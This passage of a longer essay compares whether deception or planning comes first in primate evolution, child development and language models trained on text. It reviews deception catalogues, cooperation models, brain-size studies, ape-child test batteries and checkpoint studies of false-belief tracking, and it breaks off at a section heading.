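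Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell (2018), in *Celebrating the Continued Importance of “Machiavellian Intelligence” Thirty Years On*, list three claims within the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis: that social species have evolved ways of coping with social life, that complex societies select for general intelligence, and that they select for social skills in particular. Only the last gives a clear reason to expect deception before planning, because greater general intelligence should improve planning too. Hopper and colleagues also point out that the hypothesis covers cooperation as well as competition, so even strong selection for social skills need not favor deceit.

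### A catalogue of tricks

Primates deceive one another so rarely that a single researcher collects only a few anecdotes. For *Tactical deception in primates*, Whiten and Byrne (1988) therefore sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists and assembled 75 candidate cases. In one, a baboon being chased suddenly stared at the horizon as if it had spotted a predator. Its pursuer stopped to look and never resumed the chase.

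In another case, a female hamadryas baboon spent 20 minutes shifting about two metres, without standing up, until she was behind a rock. There she groomed a young male, something the group's leader often did not tolerate. From where he was resting, the leader could see her back but not her hands or the young male. If she meant to end up there, she was planning as well as deceiving.

Raw counts of deception records are biased towards the species that researchers watch most. Suppose a catalogue holds 200 records and 5% of field research concerns one kind of monkey. If all primates deceived equally often, about 10 records should involve that monkey, so 30 would be three times the expected number. In *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, Byrne and Whiten (1992) adjusted a larger catalogue for differences in study effort. Baboons, and especially chimpanzees and bonobos, still had more records than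 expected. Strepsirrhines, the group that includes lemurs and lorises, had none.

Byrne and Whiten attributed the differences more to life on the savannah and a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, than to any particular social structure. This is slightly at odds with the hypothesis that social life starts the process.

### What an anecdote can show

An experienced observer's report is good evidence that an animal's behavior misled another animal, but poor evidence of how often this happens or whether the animal intended it. Suppose that baboons being chased look at the horizon for innocent reasons in 1% of chases, and that this stops the pursuer half the time. Researchers who together watch 2,000 chases will see about ten apparent deceptions even if no baboon ever tries to deceive, and they will probably remember those ten and forget the other chases.

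Details can make an innocent explanation less likely. Whiten and Byrne argue that the female behind the rock was not following a simple rule such as "move until I can't see the leader", because she adjusted her posture to what he could see. The observer's only reason for doubting that it was an accident was that she moved so slowly. But few of the records are this informative, and Whiten and Byrne deliberately included doubtful ones.

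Adjusting for study effort doesn't correct for observers' expectations. Whiten and Byrne themselves asked whether chimpanzee research attracts people keen to find cleverness. If observers expect large-brained species to be cunning, they may report more cunning in them, and this alone could produce a correlation between brain size and deception. Experiments would help, but they are scarce. Primatologist Katie Slocombe told Akst (2009) that a study testing capuchin monkeys' false alarm calls was one of the only experimental studies of tactical deception.

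### Deception and the neocortex

In *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004), Richard Byrne and Nadia Corp used the catalogue to test whether deception is linked to brain size. They compared 18 species, according to National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*. After controlling for observer effort, they found that species with a larger neocortex deceived more often. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect.

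Byrne argues in the University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around* (2004) that a deceiver has to learn quickly in social situations and take account of many individuals, their kinship and past dealings. On this view, the neocortex limits how well a primate can learn about others, and so how often it can deceive them.

Byrne and Corp found no significant correlation between group size and deception, although primates in larger groups should deceive more if having more rivals makes deception more rewarding. With 18 species, however, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Group size is also a crude measure of rivalry, since ten animals with shifting alliances may have more reason to deceive one another than 50 that mostly feed peacefully.

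The correlation with neocortex size also doesn't show what caused what. Rivalry may have enlarged the neocortex, as the hypothesis claims, or the neocortex may have grown for another reason, such as finding food, and made deception easier as a by-product.

### How cooperation can make deception pay

Deception might be most beneficial among animals that help one another. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) models a population with three strategies. Conditional cooperators try to help only those who help others. Honest defectors never help and don't hide it. Tactical deceivers never help either, but they hide it, for instance by waiting until nobody is watching.

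Helping gives the partner a benefit *b* and costs the helper *c*. Concealment costs the deceiver *d*. Cooperators help honest defectors by mistake in a share *s* of encounters. They also fail to recognise a deceiver with probability *q*, so they help deceivers in a share *q + s − qs*. When nearly everyone is a cooperator, the average payoffs per round are:

cooperator: b − c

deceiver: b(q + s − qs) − d

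honest defector: bs

McNally and Jackson's examples use *b* = 1.5, *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2. Suppose *d* is 0.15 and concealment works 80% of the time. A deceiver then earns 1.11, compared with 1.0 for a cooperator and 0.3 for an honest defector. Deceivers spread where honest defectors could not, because they escape the cooperators' efforts to detect cheats. If concealment works only half the time, a deceiver earns 0.75, less than a cooperator, and cannot spread.

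Successful deceivers eventually run out of cooperators to exploit. Honest defectors then do better, because concealment lowers the deceivers' payoffs, and both cooperation and deception disappear. Deception lasts in the model only if it works less well as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson set *q* to one minus the share of deceivers. With the numbers above, the population settles at about 60% cooperators and 40% deceivers. Both earn about 0.47, less than half of what they would earn if everyone cooperated.

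Alarm calls should have a similar limit. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* explains that animals should evolve to ignore a signal that is too often false, unless ignoring a true one is very harmful. A capuchin that flees from a false alarm loses some food, while one that ignores a real alarm may be eaten. Capuchins can therefore keep deceiving one another with alarm calls fairly often.

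The model supports part of the selection-pressure explanation by showing how social life can reward deception in animals that don't plan, since each deceiver follows a fixed strategy. But some cooperation has to exist before deceivers have anyone to exploit. The model also includes no planners, so it can't show whether deception would arise before planning.

McNally and Jackson tested the model's prediction that more cooperative species deceive more. They scored 24 primate species from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. They controlled for shared ancestry, neocortex ratio (the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain) and the number of papers on each species. The coefficient for cooperativeness was 0.72 (p = .005), or 0.96 (p = .010) when they left out captive animals. The outcome was the logarithm of (deception rate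 + 1), so if they used natural logarithms, a coefficient of 0.72 means that each extra kind of cooperation was associated with a rough doubling of (deception rate + 1).

In the same analysis, neocortex ratio had no significant effect. The estimate for free-ranging animals was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.63, which is compatible with no effect or a large one, so the result doesn't refute Byrne and Corp. But part of the link they found may exist because species with a larger neocortex also cooperate in more ways. McNally and Jackson describe their comparison as only initial support for their model, since it relies almost entirely on the same kind of anecdote.

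### Food that rewards foresight

Foraging, as well as competition with rivals, may have led primates to evolve large brains. Fruit grows in scattered patches and ripens at different times, so an animal that remembers where the trees are and anticipates when they will fruit can eat better than one that wanders. Selection could therefore favor planning even in an animal with nobody to deceive. This pressure may be very old. *Primate comparative neuroscience using magnetic resonance imaging* describes the view that early primates fed on insects, nectar and flowers among small branches, where food was rich but hard to predict.

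The best-known evidence for this account is a 2017 comparison of 144 species by DeCasien, Williams and Higham. Hopper and colleagues report that diet predicted relative brain size better than sociality did. Powell and colleagues also questioned the link between brain size and group size that year, and instead found links to diet, home range and activity period. A later reanalysis, *Why big brains?*, included diet in all of its best models for primates, but also found some support for two measures of sociality.

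These results don't necessarily conflict with Byrne and Corp's, because DeCasien and colleagues looked at the whole brain, while Byrne and Corp found that the neocortex in particular predicted deception. *Primate encephalization* (Lefebvre, 2012) describes an analysis in which diet and lifespan best predicted relative brain size, while group size and lifespan best predicted the relative size of the neocortex.

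The usual statistical method may also mislead. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, point out that it assumes brains adapt instantly when a species changes its diet or social life. They instead let brain size, adjusted for body size, move gradually towards an optimum:

expected change per unit of time = −α × (brain size − optimum)

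Here α is the rate of adaptation, and a species covers half the distance to its optimum in one half-life, (ln 2)/α. With a half-life of 10 million years, a species that began eating leaves would make half of the expected change in 10 million years and three quarters in 20 million. In the best model for 128 species, the estimated half-life was longer than the 73 million years covered by the family tree, though very uncertain. Many primates' brains may therefore still reflect how their ancestors lived.

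With this method, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. Shifts to more complex social systems generally went with larger brains, and shifts to eating leaves went with smaller ones.

The diet result is weaker evidence for foresight than it might seem. Grabowski and colleagues found that shrinking brains in leaf-eaters explain the pattern better than growing brains in fruit-eaters. Leaves need a large digestive system, which may leave less energy for the brain. The researchers do not rule out that finding fruit helped to keep brains large. But none of these studies measured planning, and a primate with a good memory could find plenty of fruit without planning.

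### When abilities rise together

In 2011, Reader, Hager and Laland compared five abilities across species: tactical deception, social learning, innovation, tool use and extractive foraging (getting at hidden food). Lefebvre reports that a single principal component, the weighted sum of the measures that captures the most variation, explained 65% of the variation in all five. If every pair of measures had the same correlation *r*, this component would explain (1 + 4r)/5 of the variation, so 65% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

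Species that deceive more therefore tend to use tools and innovate more. Lefebvre notes that a species' position on the factor common to these behaviors also correlates with its performance in laboratory tests. Observers who expect cleverness in some species could produce the first pattern by reporting more of all these behaviors in them, but biased field reports are a harder way to explain the correlation with laboratory tests.

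If planning depends on deception, that could contribute to a common factor, but so could a shared prerequisite such as fast learning. Tool use is also only a rough proxy for planning, since using many tools takes just one step. With a correlation of 0.56, some species could still show the reverse pattern, such as planning several steps ahead without being able to deceive.

The common factor also counts against the claim that rivalry selected for deception in particular. If competition with rivals favored deception and foraging for hidden food favored tool use, and the two abilities had little in common, they should vary separately across species unless societies and diets varied together. When Reader and colleagues added group size and two measures of diet to their analysis, all three loaded on a second component, separate from the abilities. The simplest interpretation is that selection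 acted on some general capacity. Social competition or foraging could have enlarged that capacity, and either would have improved both deception and planning. Which of the two an animal showed first would then depend on its opportunities.

Social and nonsocial abilities can still vary separately. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) tested 96 lemurs from six species. Species that live in larger groups did better on the social task but not on the nonsocial one. Six species is a small sample, but the result suggests that social life can improve social skills without improving cognition in general, as the third version of the Machiavellian hypothesis claims.

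### Four stickers and two baskets

Baimel and colleagues tested the Machiavellian hypothesis against the rival hypothesis that culture, not competition, drove the growth of human brains. Under this hypothesis, people accumulated useful knowledge, and selection favoured those who were best at learning it from others. Theory of mind would then have evolved mainly to help people learn, and only later to help them outwit each other.

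The researchers had 280 children in Vancouver, aged about three to seven, play a game with stickers. The child divided four stickers between two baskets. An adult opponent chose one basket, and the child kept the other. Before playing, each child watched another adult play three rounds against the same opponent, which showed how to divide the stickers and what the opponent would do.

| Condition | What the child saw | Best split for the child | Children who split evenly in round 1 |
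|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The stickers stayed hidden | Even, if the opponent wants stickers | 62% |
| Even | Two in each basket | Even, if the opponent wants stickers | 91% |
| Nice | Three and one; the opponent took one | Uneven | 28% |
| Selfish | Three and one; the opponent took three | Even | 28% |

The nice and selfish conditions are the most informative, because the children saw the same split in both but opposite behaviour from the opponent. A child who used what she had learned about the opponent should have split the stickers unevenly against the nice one and evenly against the selfish one. The children made even splits equally often in both conditions, so they were copying the adult. Against the selfish opponent, a child who copied the three-and-one split for all four rounds won four stickers, when even splits would have won her eight. The children adjusted only slightly from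 round to round.

Theory of mind did not predict which children won the most stickers, but children with better theory of mind copied fewer of the five irrelevant actions, such as tapping each sticker twice, that the adult had performed before dividing the stickers. Baimel and colleagues take the difference in copying as evidence that children use theory of mind to learn selectively.

But the adults' demonstration was also the children's introduction to the game, so some children may have thought that an uneven split was one of the rules. Four rounds also gave the children little time to discover a better strategy. In the ten-day hiding game described earlier, most children began to deceive only after several days of losing treats. Even if children do learn from adults before they compete, our ancestors may not have evolved the two behaviors in that order.

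The sticker game also did not test deception, since the child had nothing to conceal. It rewarded predicting an opponent's reply, which is a small part of strategic planning. The results suggest that children may copy adults before they do much strategic thinking of their own. This is broadly compatible with the selection-pressure explanation, but if that explanation is right, the first ability rewarded in human childhood may be neither deception nor planning.

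### Dating deception against planning

Comparisons across primates link deception to brain size, cooperation and tool use, but they don't show whether deception or planning evolved first. Behaviour rarely leaves fossils, so researchers would have to reconstruct the order from living species and their family tree.

Researchers could score each species as having both abilities, neither, only deception or only planning, then use a statistical model to estimate how often lineages moved between these states. The dependency reading predicts that no lineage goes from neither ability to planning alone. The selection reading allows this step and predicts that it happens more often where foresight helps animals get food and rivals matter little. Researchers could test whether a model that forbids the step fits the data better than one that permits it.

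Monkeys would be essential to such a test. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* dates the split between apes and Old World monkeys to between 24 and 29 million years ago. If all apes turned out to deceive and to plan for later needs, while Old World monkeys such as baboons deceived but never planned, the simplest explanation would be that deception arose before the split and planning arose afterwards, among the apes. If the monkeys could also do both, both abilities would probably be older than the split, and this comparison would not show which came first.

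Even a clear result would count as only one case, because the apes would have inherited planning from a common ancestor. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* cites reports of deception in birds, foxes, squirrels and hoofed mammals, so more cases may exist outside the primates. The crows that chose tools for later use would be obvious candidates.

Researchers would also need comparable tests of planning in many species. McNally and Jackson had deception data for 24 primate species, but tool-saving experiments like those done with apes have covered only a few. Researchers would also have to show that species with no recorded deception really don't deceive. If a species yields one record of deception for every 100 papers on average, there is about a 61% chance that 50 papers about it will contain none.

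It is hard to tell which of two traits evolved first, even when both are easy to measure. One study found no evidence that primates' brain size changes later than their body size. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* reanalysed that study's data with better statistics, separating groups of primates that differ in relative brain size, and found that body size did seem to change first. An order inferred from anecdotes about behaviour would probably depend even more on the method.

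The aye-aye would be a useful primate to test. This lemur forages mostly alone at night and digs grubs out of wood, so it has hidden food to reach and few companions to mislead. Grabowski and colleagues also found weak evidence of a shift in relative brain size in its lineage. If aye-ayes could plan several steps ahead but could not learn to deceive even when deception was rewarded, planning would seem to have evolved without deception, unless their ancestors could once deceive and lost the ability.

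## Do the developmental and evolutionary sequences agree?

Although evolution works over millions of years through births and deaths, and children develop over a few years through growth and learning, biologists have long had reasons to doubt that the two processes are independent. If they were independent, finding that abilities appear in the same order in both would suggest that something about the abilities themselves forces that order. Six unrelated abilities could appear in 720 different orders, so two independent processes would rarely produce the same one by chance.

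### From Haeckel to changes in timing

In 1866, the German biologist Ernst Haeckel claimed that each individual's development rapidly repeats the evolution of its species. On this theory of recapitulation, an embryo passes through the adult forms of its ancestors because evolution adds new stages to the end of development. If evolution always worked this way, the two sequences would agree even when later stages didn't need earlier ones. If a species evolved deception and then planning, its young would deceive before they could plan, simply because planning was added later.

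Karl Ernst von Baer had already rejected an earlier version of recapitulation in 1828. He held that the embryos of different species start out alike and then diverge, so a human embryo may resemble a fish embryo but never an adult fish. If minds develop the same way, young children should resemble young apes more than adult apes.

Biologists had largely abandoned recapitulation as a general law by the early 20th century. Stephen Jay Gould traced its rise and fall in *Ontogeny and Phylogeny* (1977). According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, he drew attention to changes in developmental timing, which can make a trait appear earlier or later. Suppose the young of an ancestral species deceived at three and planned at five. If planning later came to develop twice as fast, their descendants would plan at two and a half, before they could deceive. But if planning depended on deception, they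 still couldn't plan until they were three.

Developmental timing can differ even between closely related species. *Bonobos exhibit delayed development of social behavior and cognition relative to chimpanzees* (Wobber, Wrangham and Hare, 2010) reports such a difference in behaviour related to competition over food.

Two years after Gould's book, *A developmental model for the evolution of language and intelligence* (Parker and Gibson, 1979) revived recapitulation as an account of how the mind evolved, using the stages that psychologist Jean Piaget had described in children. In this model, the common ancestor of humans and great apes had abilities like those of children aged one to four, which evolved because they helped it extract hidden food with tools. The first hominids relied more on this way of feeding and could talk about food roughly as two-year-olds do. Their descendants reasoned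 like children aged four to seven, which helped them hunt, make stone tools and build shelters.

In this model, the main selection pressure comes from foraging rather than from rivals, as in the Machiavellian hypothesis, so there is no particular reason to expect deception before planning. The model also can't be independent evidence that the two sequences agree, because Parker and Gibson inferred early hominids' abilities partly from children's development.

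### Six abilities compared

An ability that monkeys and apes share is probably older than one that only apes have. In Byrne and Whiten's catalogue of deception, monkeys and apes in general showed signs of working out what another animal could see, but signs of attributing intentions to others came mainly from great apes, especially chimpanzees and bonobos.

The table compares abilities in pairs, using the children's ages given earlier.

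| Pair of abilities | Order in children | Order in evolution | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple planning and misleading acts | Simple planning probably first | Monkeys and apes do both | Unknown |
| Misleading acts and tracking what others see | Both begin at around one year | Both occur across monkeys and apes | Matched |
| Tracking what others see and false-belief understanding | Tracking first | Tracking probably first | Matched |
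| Lying and false-belief understanding | First false denials before most children pass the tests | False-belief understanding first, if apes have it | Reversed or unknown |
| Lying and multi-step planning | Lying first | Multi-step planning first | Reversed |
| Simple and multi-step planning | Simple planning first | Simple planning presumably first | Matched |
| Misleading acts and multi-step planning | Misleading acts first | Unclear, because monkeys' planning is less well studied | Unknown |

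The three matches are weak evidence for dependency between deception and planning. Anyone who can plan several steps can plan one, so the match in planning is almost guaranteed. Similarly, a child has to grasp that Jill didn't see her toy move to understand why she will look for it in the wrong place. The match between misleading others and tracking what they see is partly a result of the method, because Byrne and Whiten drew their evidence for both from the same records of deception.

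Lying and multi-step planning appear in opposite orders in development and evolution. Apes can use up to three tools in sequence, but no wild ape can lie in the sense used here, which requires making a statement. Planning several steps therefore doesn't require lying, though it may still require simpler kinds of deception.

False-belief understanding is harder to place in the evolutionary sequence. In eye-tracking experiments, apes have looked towards the place where a misinformed person would search, but researchers disagree about whether this shows an understanding of belief. If it does, false-belief understanding evolved before lying. Children develop the two in the opposite order, unless their earliest denials aren't real lies.

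The most important pair for the dependency reading is misleading acts and multi-step planning, and there the evolutionary order is unknown.

### The same tests for apes and children

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 and 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes. The social tasks involved copying, communicating, and working out what others were looking at or trying to do.

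| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks overall | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Social tasks overall | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Pointing to a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

On the physical tasks, the children matched the chimpanzees and did better than the orangutans. On the social tasks, they did about twice as well as either ape. Copying, which was tested in just three trials, makes up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still large.

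Chimpanzees in these tests were well ahead of two-and-a-half-year-olds at using a stick and far behind them at copying. These results don't fit a single developmental sequence that children and apes move through at different speeds, because chimpanzees would then resemble children of one particular age in everything they do.

In all three species, individuals with better inhibitory control did better on the physical tasks but not on the social ones. Inhibitory control may therefore matter more for solving problems with objects than for understanding other individuals, at least in tasks like these.

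The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so they had much more time than the children to learn about sticks. In *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes*, Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues (2014) gave nine social and five physical tasks to 48 children and 49 chimpanzees and bonobos, all about two to four years old. (The abstract gives 42 apes, but the groups in the text add up to 49.) They defined each task's age of emergence as the first age at which at least half of the group passed.

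At age two, the apes did about as well as the children on the physical tasks but worse on the social ones. By age four, the children were ahead on both. The children passed nine of the 14 tasks at age two and all 14 by age four, while the apes passed four tasks at age two and eight by age four (nine according to the paper's table of ages).

To see whether the apes would catch up, Wobber and colleagues tested 44 young apes in each of three years, covering ages two to eight. The apes' scores rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points on the physical tasks and 6.1 on the social ones. The scores of two-year-old and four-year-old children had differed by more than 30 points. The apes followed another individual's gaze by age three, but most couldn't work out what someone wanted from his failed attempt until age seven. Children begin to do both in their first year. The two abilities therefore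 seem to develop in the same order in apes and children, but years apart in apes.

Some of the ages are uncertain. Most of the apes were orphans, so the researchers had to estimate their ages from their weight and teeth. A human tested both groups, which may have favoured the children, although the researchers cite studies in which chimpanzees did about as well with a human demonstrator as with another chimpanzee.

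A more serious problem for comparing sequences is that individuals varied so much that an order calculated from group averages may describe few of them. Only a third of the children fitted the most common order of all 14 tasks, and some of those fitted it only because they had passed every task, which is consistent with any order. Among the apes of the same ages, 8% fitted the apes' most common order and none fitted the children's. By a standard measure of consistency, only the children's five physical tasks formed a reliable sequence.

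Neither battery tested deception, false-belief understanding or multi-step planning. The social tasks mostly involved communicating with or learning from a helpful adult, while deception usually involves competition. Wobber and colleagues cite research in which chimpanzees did better in competitive tasks than in cooperative ones, so the batteries may underestimate the social skills apes would use to deceive.

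### Prerequisites in one species but not the other

Wobber and colleagues also looked for prerequisites. They counted task A as a prerequisite for task B if no individual passed B without passing A.

In one of the easiest tasks, an adult teasingly pulled a toy away, and the child or ape passed if it looked at the adult's face. This task met the criterion for a prerequisite to seven other tasks in children but only one in apes. No physical task was a prerequisite for a social task in children, but several were in apes.

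An easy task can meet this criterion by chance. Suppose 90% of apes pass task A, only five pass task B, and the two results are unrelated. The chance that all five also passed A is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If 30 apes had passed B, the chance would be about 4%. Wobber and colleagues note that the two prerequisites shared by children and apes arose mainly because few apes passed the later tasks.

The differences between the species are more interesting. If a physical ability required the social skill in the teasing task, it should require it in apes too. The social skill may instead facilitate children's learning about objects, because children learn so much from other people. This would matter less to an ape that learns mainly by handling things.

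The same could be true of deception and planning. Even if every child could deceive before they could plan, the order might reflect how human children learn to plan, and another species could learn differently.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Children and apes inherited much of their development from a common ancestor, which Herrmann and colleagues place about six million years ago. If that ancestor's young deceived before they planned, human and ape young may do so because the order has not changed in either lineage. The evolutionary and developmental sequences are also linked because evolution works partly by changing development.

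Both sequences may also reflect similar rewards, since apes compete with rivals for food and children compete with siblings for toys and attention.

The methods of measurement aren't independent either. The survey of parents that produced the earliest ages for deception drew on examples from chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, antelopes and birds, according to the University of Bristol. This makes it easier to compare children with animals, but it also means the researchers were looking for animal-like deception in children. Comparing such simple deceptions with planning in difficult puzzles would tend to make deception appear first in both children and apes.

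A simple model shows how much these connections weaken the evidence. Suppose there is no dependency. With probability *c*, shared causes make the second sequence follow the first, and otherwise either order is equally likely. The two sequences then agree with probability

c + (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2.

If there is a dependency, the developmental and evolutionary sequences always agree, so observing agreement multiplies the odds of a dependency by 2/(1 + *c*). This doubles the odds when *c* is 0 but raises them by only about 11% when *c* is 0.8.

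Disagreement is more informative than agreement. With *c* at 0.8, the sequences disagree 10% of the time if there is no dependency and never if there is one, so a single confirmed disagreement would rule dependency out. But real tests have errors. If the comparison is wrong 5% of the time, disagreement will appear in 14% of cases without dependency and 5% of cases with it, which makes an apparent disagreement nearly three times as likely without dependency.

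### A clear inversion, but not of deception and planning

Apes and children differ most clearly in the order in which they learn to copy solutions and use tools. In Wobber and colleagues' study, most children could copy a demonstrated solution by age three and use a tool to get a reward by age four. Most of the apes they followed could use the tool by age seven but still couldn't copy the solution at eight.

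Herrmann and colleagues' larger study shows the same inversion in individuals. About 78 of the 106 chimpanzees used the stick successfully. The chimpanzees copied a solution in only about 32 of their 318 trials, so even if a different animal succeeded each time, at least 45 chimpanzees used the stick but never copied a solution. By the same reasoning, at least 65 of the 105 children copied at least once but failed to use the stick.

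The chimpanzees may have been able to copy but not interested, and the tool task gave each individual only one trial. But guessing or lapses of attention can't easily explain such large numbers on both sides, so it is unlikely that either ability is a prerequisite for the other.

To get comparable evidence about deception and planning, researchers would have to give the same apes and children both a competitive hiding game and a problem that takes several steps to solve.

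## What does each reading predict for systems trained to predict text?

Researchers can watch abilities develop in language models in a way that is impossible with evolution and difficult with children. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and researchers can give every checkpoint the same tests. They can also choose the training text and could, in principle, train one model on stories full of lies and another on recipes and travel plans.

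### What prediction rewards

At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Its error is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that comes next. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average error.

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) use short passages to test whether models keep track of beliefs. In one, David puts some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The model then has to predict the next word in a sentence about where David thinks the wine is. If that word is "garage", a model that gave it a probability of 0.5 has an error of 1 bit, while one that gave it 0.9 has an error of 0.15 bits. Keeping track of David's belief therefore reduces the error by 0.85 bits.

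If Marta moves the wine without David knowing, a model can predict the story better by tracking where David thinks the wine is. This helps equally whether she moved it to cool it or to trick him. Training rewards a model for predicting what a liar will say next, just as it rewards predicting the next step of a recipe, but it doesn't reward misleading anyone. Adults who could already lie and plan wrote nearly all of the training text, so training has no equivalent of a toddler's early years, when small tricks work and long plans are out of reach.

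The order in which a model learns patterns should depend on how common each pattern is and how many examples the model needs to learn it. Suppose one pattern occurs once in a million words and takes 1,000 examples to learn, while another occurs 20 times in a million words and takes 100,000 examples. The model will learn the first after a billion words and the second after five billion, although the second is more common.

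Liu and colleagues describe a related proposal, the quantization hypothesis, in which a model learns separate skills in whatever order best reduces its total error. This is close to the selection reading, except that skills are favored for reducing prediction error rather than for increasing the number of offspring.

### What should happen if the text changes

On the dependency reading, deception is a component of strategic planning, so a model should learn to deceive no later than it learns to plan, whatever text it is trained on. On the selection reading, the components of planning still come first, but deception is not one of them. The order in which a model learns deception and planning should then depend on its training text, and the order found in apes is no evidence of which it will learn first.

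| Training text | If planning depends on deception | If the order follows the text |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary mixture | Planning never comes first | The more common and learnable pattern comes first |
| Many plans, few lies | Planning still waits for deception | Planning probably comes first |
| No lies at all | Planning fails to appear, unless the model learns to deceive some other way | Planning appears much as before |

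The last comparison is hard to make because removing every lie from a collection of texts would also remove much of what a model could learn from them about beliefs. The model might plan badly when other people are involved for that reason alone.

It's unclear which pattern ordinary text favours. Instructions, itineraries, proofs and computer programs are common, and their later steps depend on earlier ones. But people usually write down the plan they chose and leave out the ones they rejected. A model may therefore learn to reproduce plans long before it can choose among them.

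Models and children also have different limitations. A child has to hold the steps of a plan in mind, while a language model can refer back to everything in the passage it is processing. If children plan late mainly because their memory is limited, models won't necessarily show the same delay.

### Ninety-one tasks in ten models

Liu and colleagues tested the general claim that components come first. Their implicit curriculum hypothesis is that models acquire skills in a stable order that reflects how the skills combine, although nobody arranges the training text as a course. They wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones and tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They used about 20 checkpoints from each model, covering up to its first trillion tokens.

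Copying came first, along with working out whom a pronoun refers to in an easy sentence. Capitalizing letters came next, then forming plurals and "-ing" forms, then translation. Most composite tasks and other difficult ones came last.

More than a quarter of the 76 comparisons broke the expected order. (The paper doesn't explain why 38 composites produce 76 comparisons.) The rest include ties. Successive checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart, so a composite could come slightly before its component without the researchers noticing. Some composites, such as translating a word and spelling the result backwards, stayed near zero throughout training, so they couldn't have broken the expected order.

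The agreement between models looks more impressive, but both dependency and similar training text would produce it. The correlation of 0.81 given earlier is the mean for 45 pairs of models, with individual correlations ranging from 0.64 to 0.93. (The text gives the number of models as nine, but 45 pairs require ten, which is how many appear in the table of correlations.) Two models trained on much the same web pages encounter the same patterns equally often, so the selection reading predicts that they will learn those patterns in much the same order.

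Of these models, Amber trained mainly on prose and Crystal on a mixture with much more code, yet their orders had a correlation of 0.87, higher than the average pair's. This is some evidence that frequency alone does not set the order. But programmers write comments and documentation in English, so the two mixtures probably overlap, and copying may be easy to learn from almost any text.

The correlations above use a fixed pass mark of 80%. When Liu and colleagues instead used a set fraction of each model's best score, the mean correlation fell to between 0.50 and 0.53, and some pairs fell below 0.1. They suggest that the relative measure is misleading for weak models. For example, a model whose best score on a task is 10% reaches four-fifths of that at 8%, when it still can't do the task.

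That is a fair objection, but a fixed mark partly ranks tasks by difficulty. If a model starts learning two tasks at the same time but improves more slowly on one, it will pass 80% on that one later.

Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a composite task would rise during training, using other tasks that the model represented internally in a similar way. The predictions were good when they could use other composites, but the average error rose by 0.135, on a scale from 0 to 1, with only simple tasks. Combining skills therefore seems to be partly a separate skill. If so, a model could have every component of deception or planning for some time before it could do either.

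None of the 91 tasks tested deception or strategic planning. The tasks closest to planning were arithmetic problems, such as starting with 10, subtracting 3 and multiplying by 4. Models learned these fairly late, but the steps are given in the question, so the model doesn't have to choose among sequences of steps.

### Facts before beliefs

Rivière and colleagues studied something closer to deception, the understanding of beliefs, which many lies draw on. They gave 192 passages like the one about the wine to checkpoints from two families of models, Olmo2 and Pythia. Only the Olmo2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and they did so late in training. The Pythia models, which were trained on about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance whatever their size. Rivière and colleagues cite another study of Olmo2 in which grammatical competence came much earlier than false-belief understanding,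 as it does in children.

The 13-billion-parameter model could generally identify where the object had started and finished before it could predict where the mistaken character would look. Dependency predicts this order, but questions about the object's location may simply be easier.

When asked who had put the object in its first location, the model usually gave the name of the character who moved it later. Identifying who did what seems to be another prerequisite for working out who knows what. Either the model uses a shortcut for the belief questions, or naming the person is harder than using the information about who it was, as with the inversions in Liu and colleagues' study.

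There is good evidence that the models used a shortcut. They did better than chance on false beliefs only when the last sentence contained a word such as "thinks". When the sentence was only about where the character looked, they did worse than chance. "Thinks" also made the 13-billion-parameter model more likely to choose the wrong location for characters who knew where the object was. People seldom write that Marta thinks the wine is in the fridge when she has just put it there, so in ordinary text the word is a reasonable clue that someone may be mistaken. The model seems to have learned the clue without much of the reasoning behind it, as one would expect if it learns whatever is common and easy.

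Unlike children, language models can be trained on hundreds of accounts of a false-belief test before they take it. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) explains that researchers mostly attributed earlier models' success on these tests to the many copies in the training data, and that scores fell when researchers adapted the tests.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) leaves open whether theory of mind arises from prediction alone or requires later fine-tuning. It cites a 2023 study in which only the models tuned to follow instructions did better than children on a set of theory-of-mind tasks. Rivière and colleagues' results suggest that prediction alone can make a model sensitive to beliefs, but that this sensitivity is fragile and comes only after training on far more language than anyone encounters in a lifetime.

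### Models and children learning language

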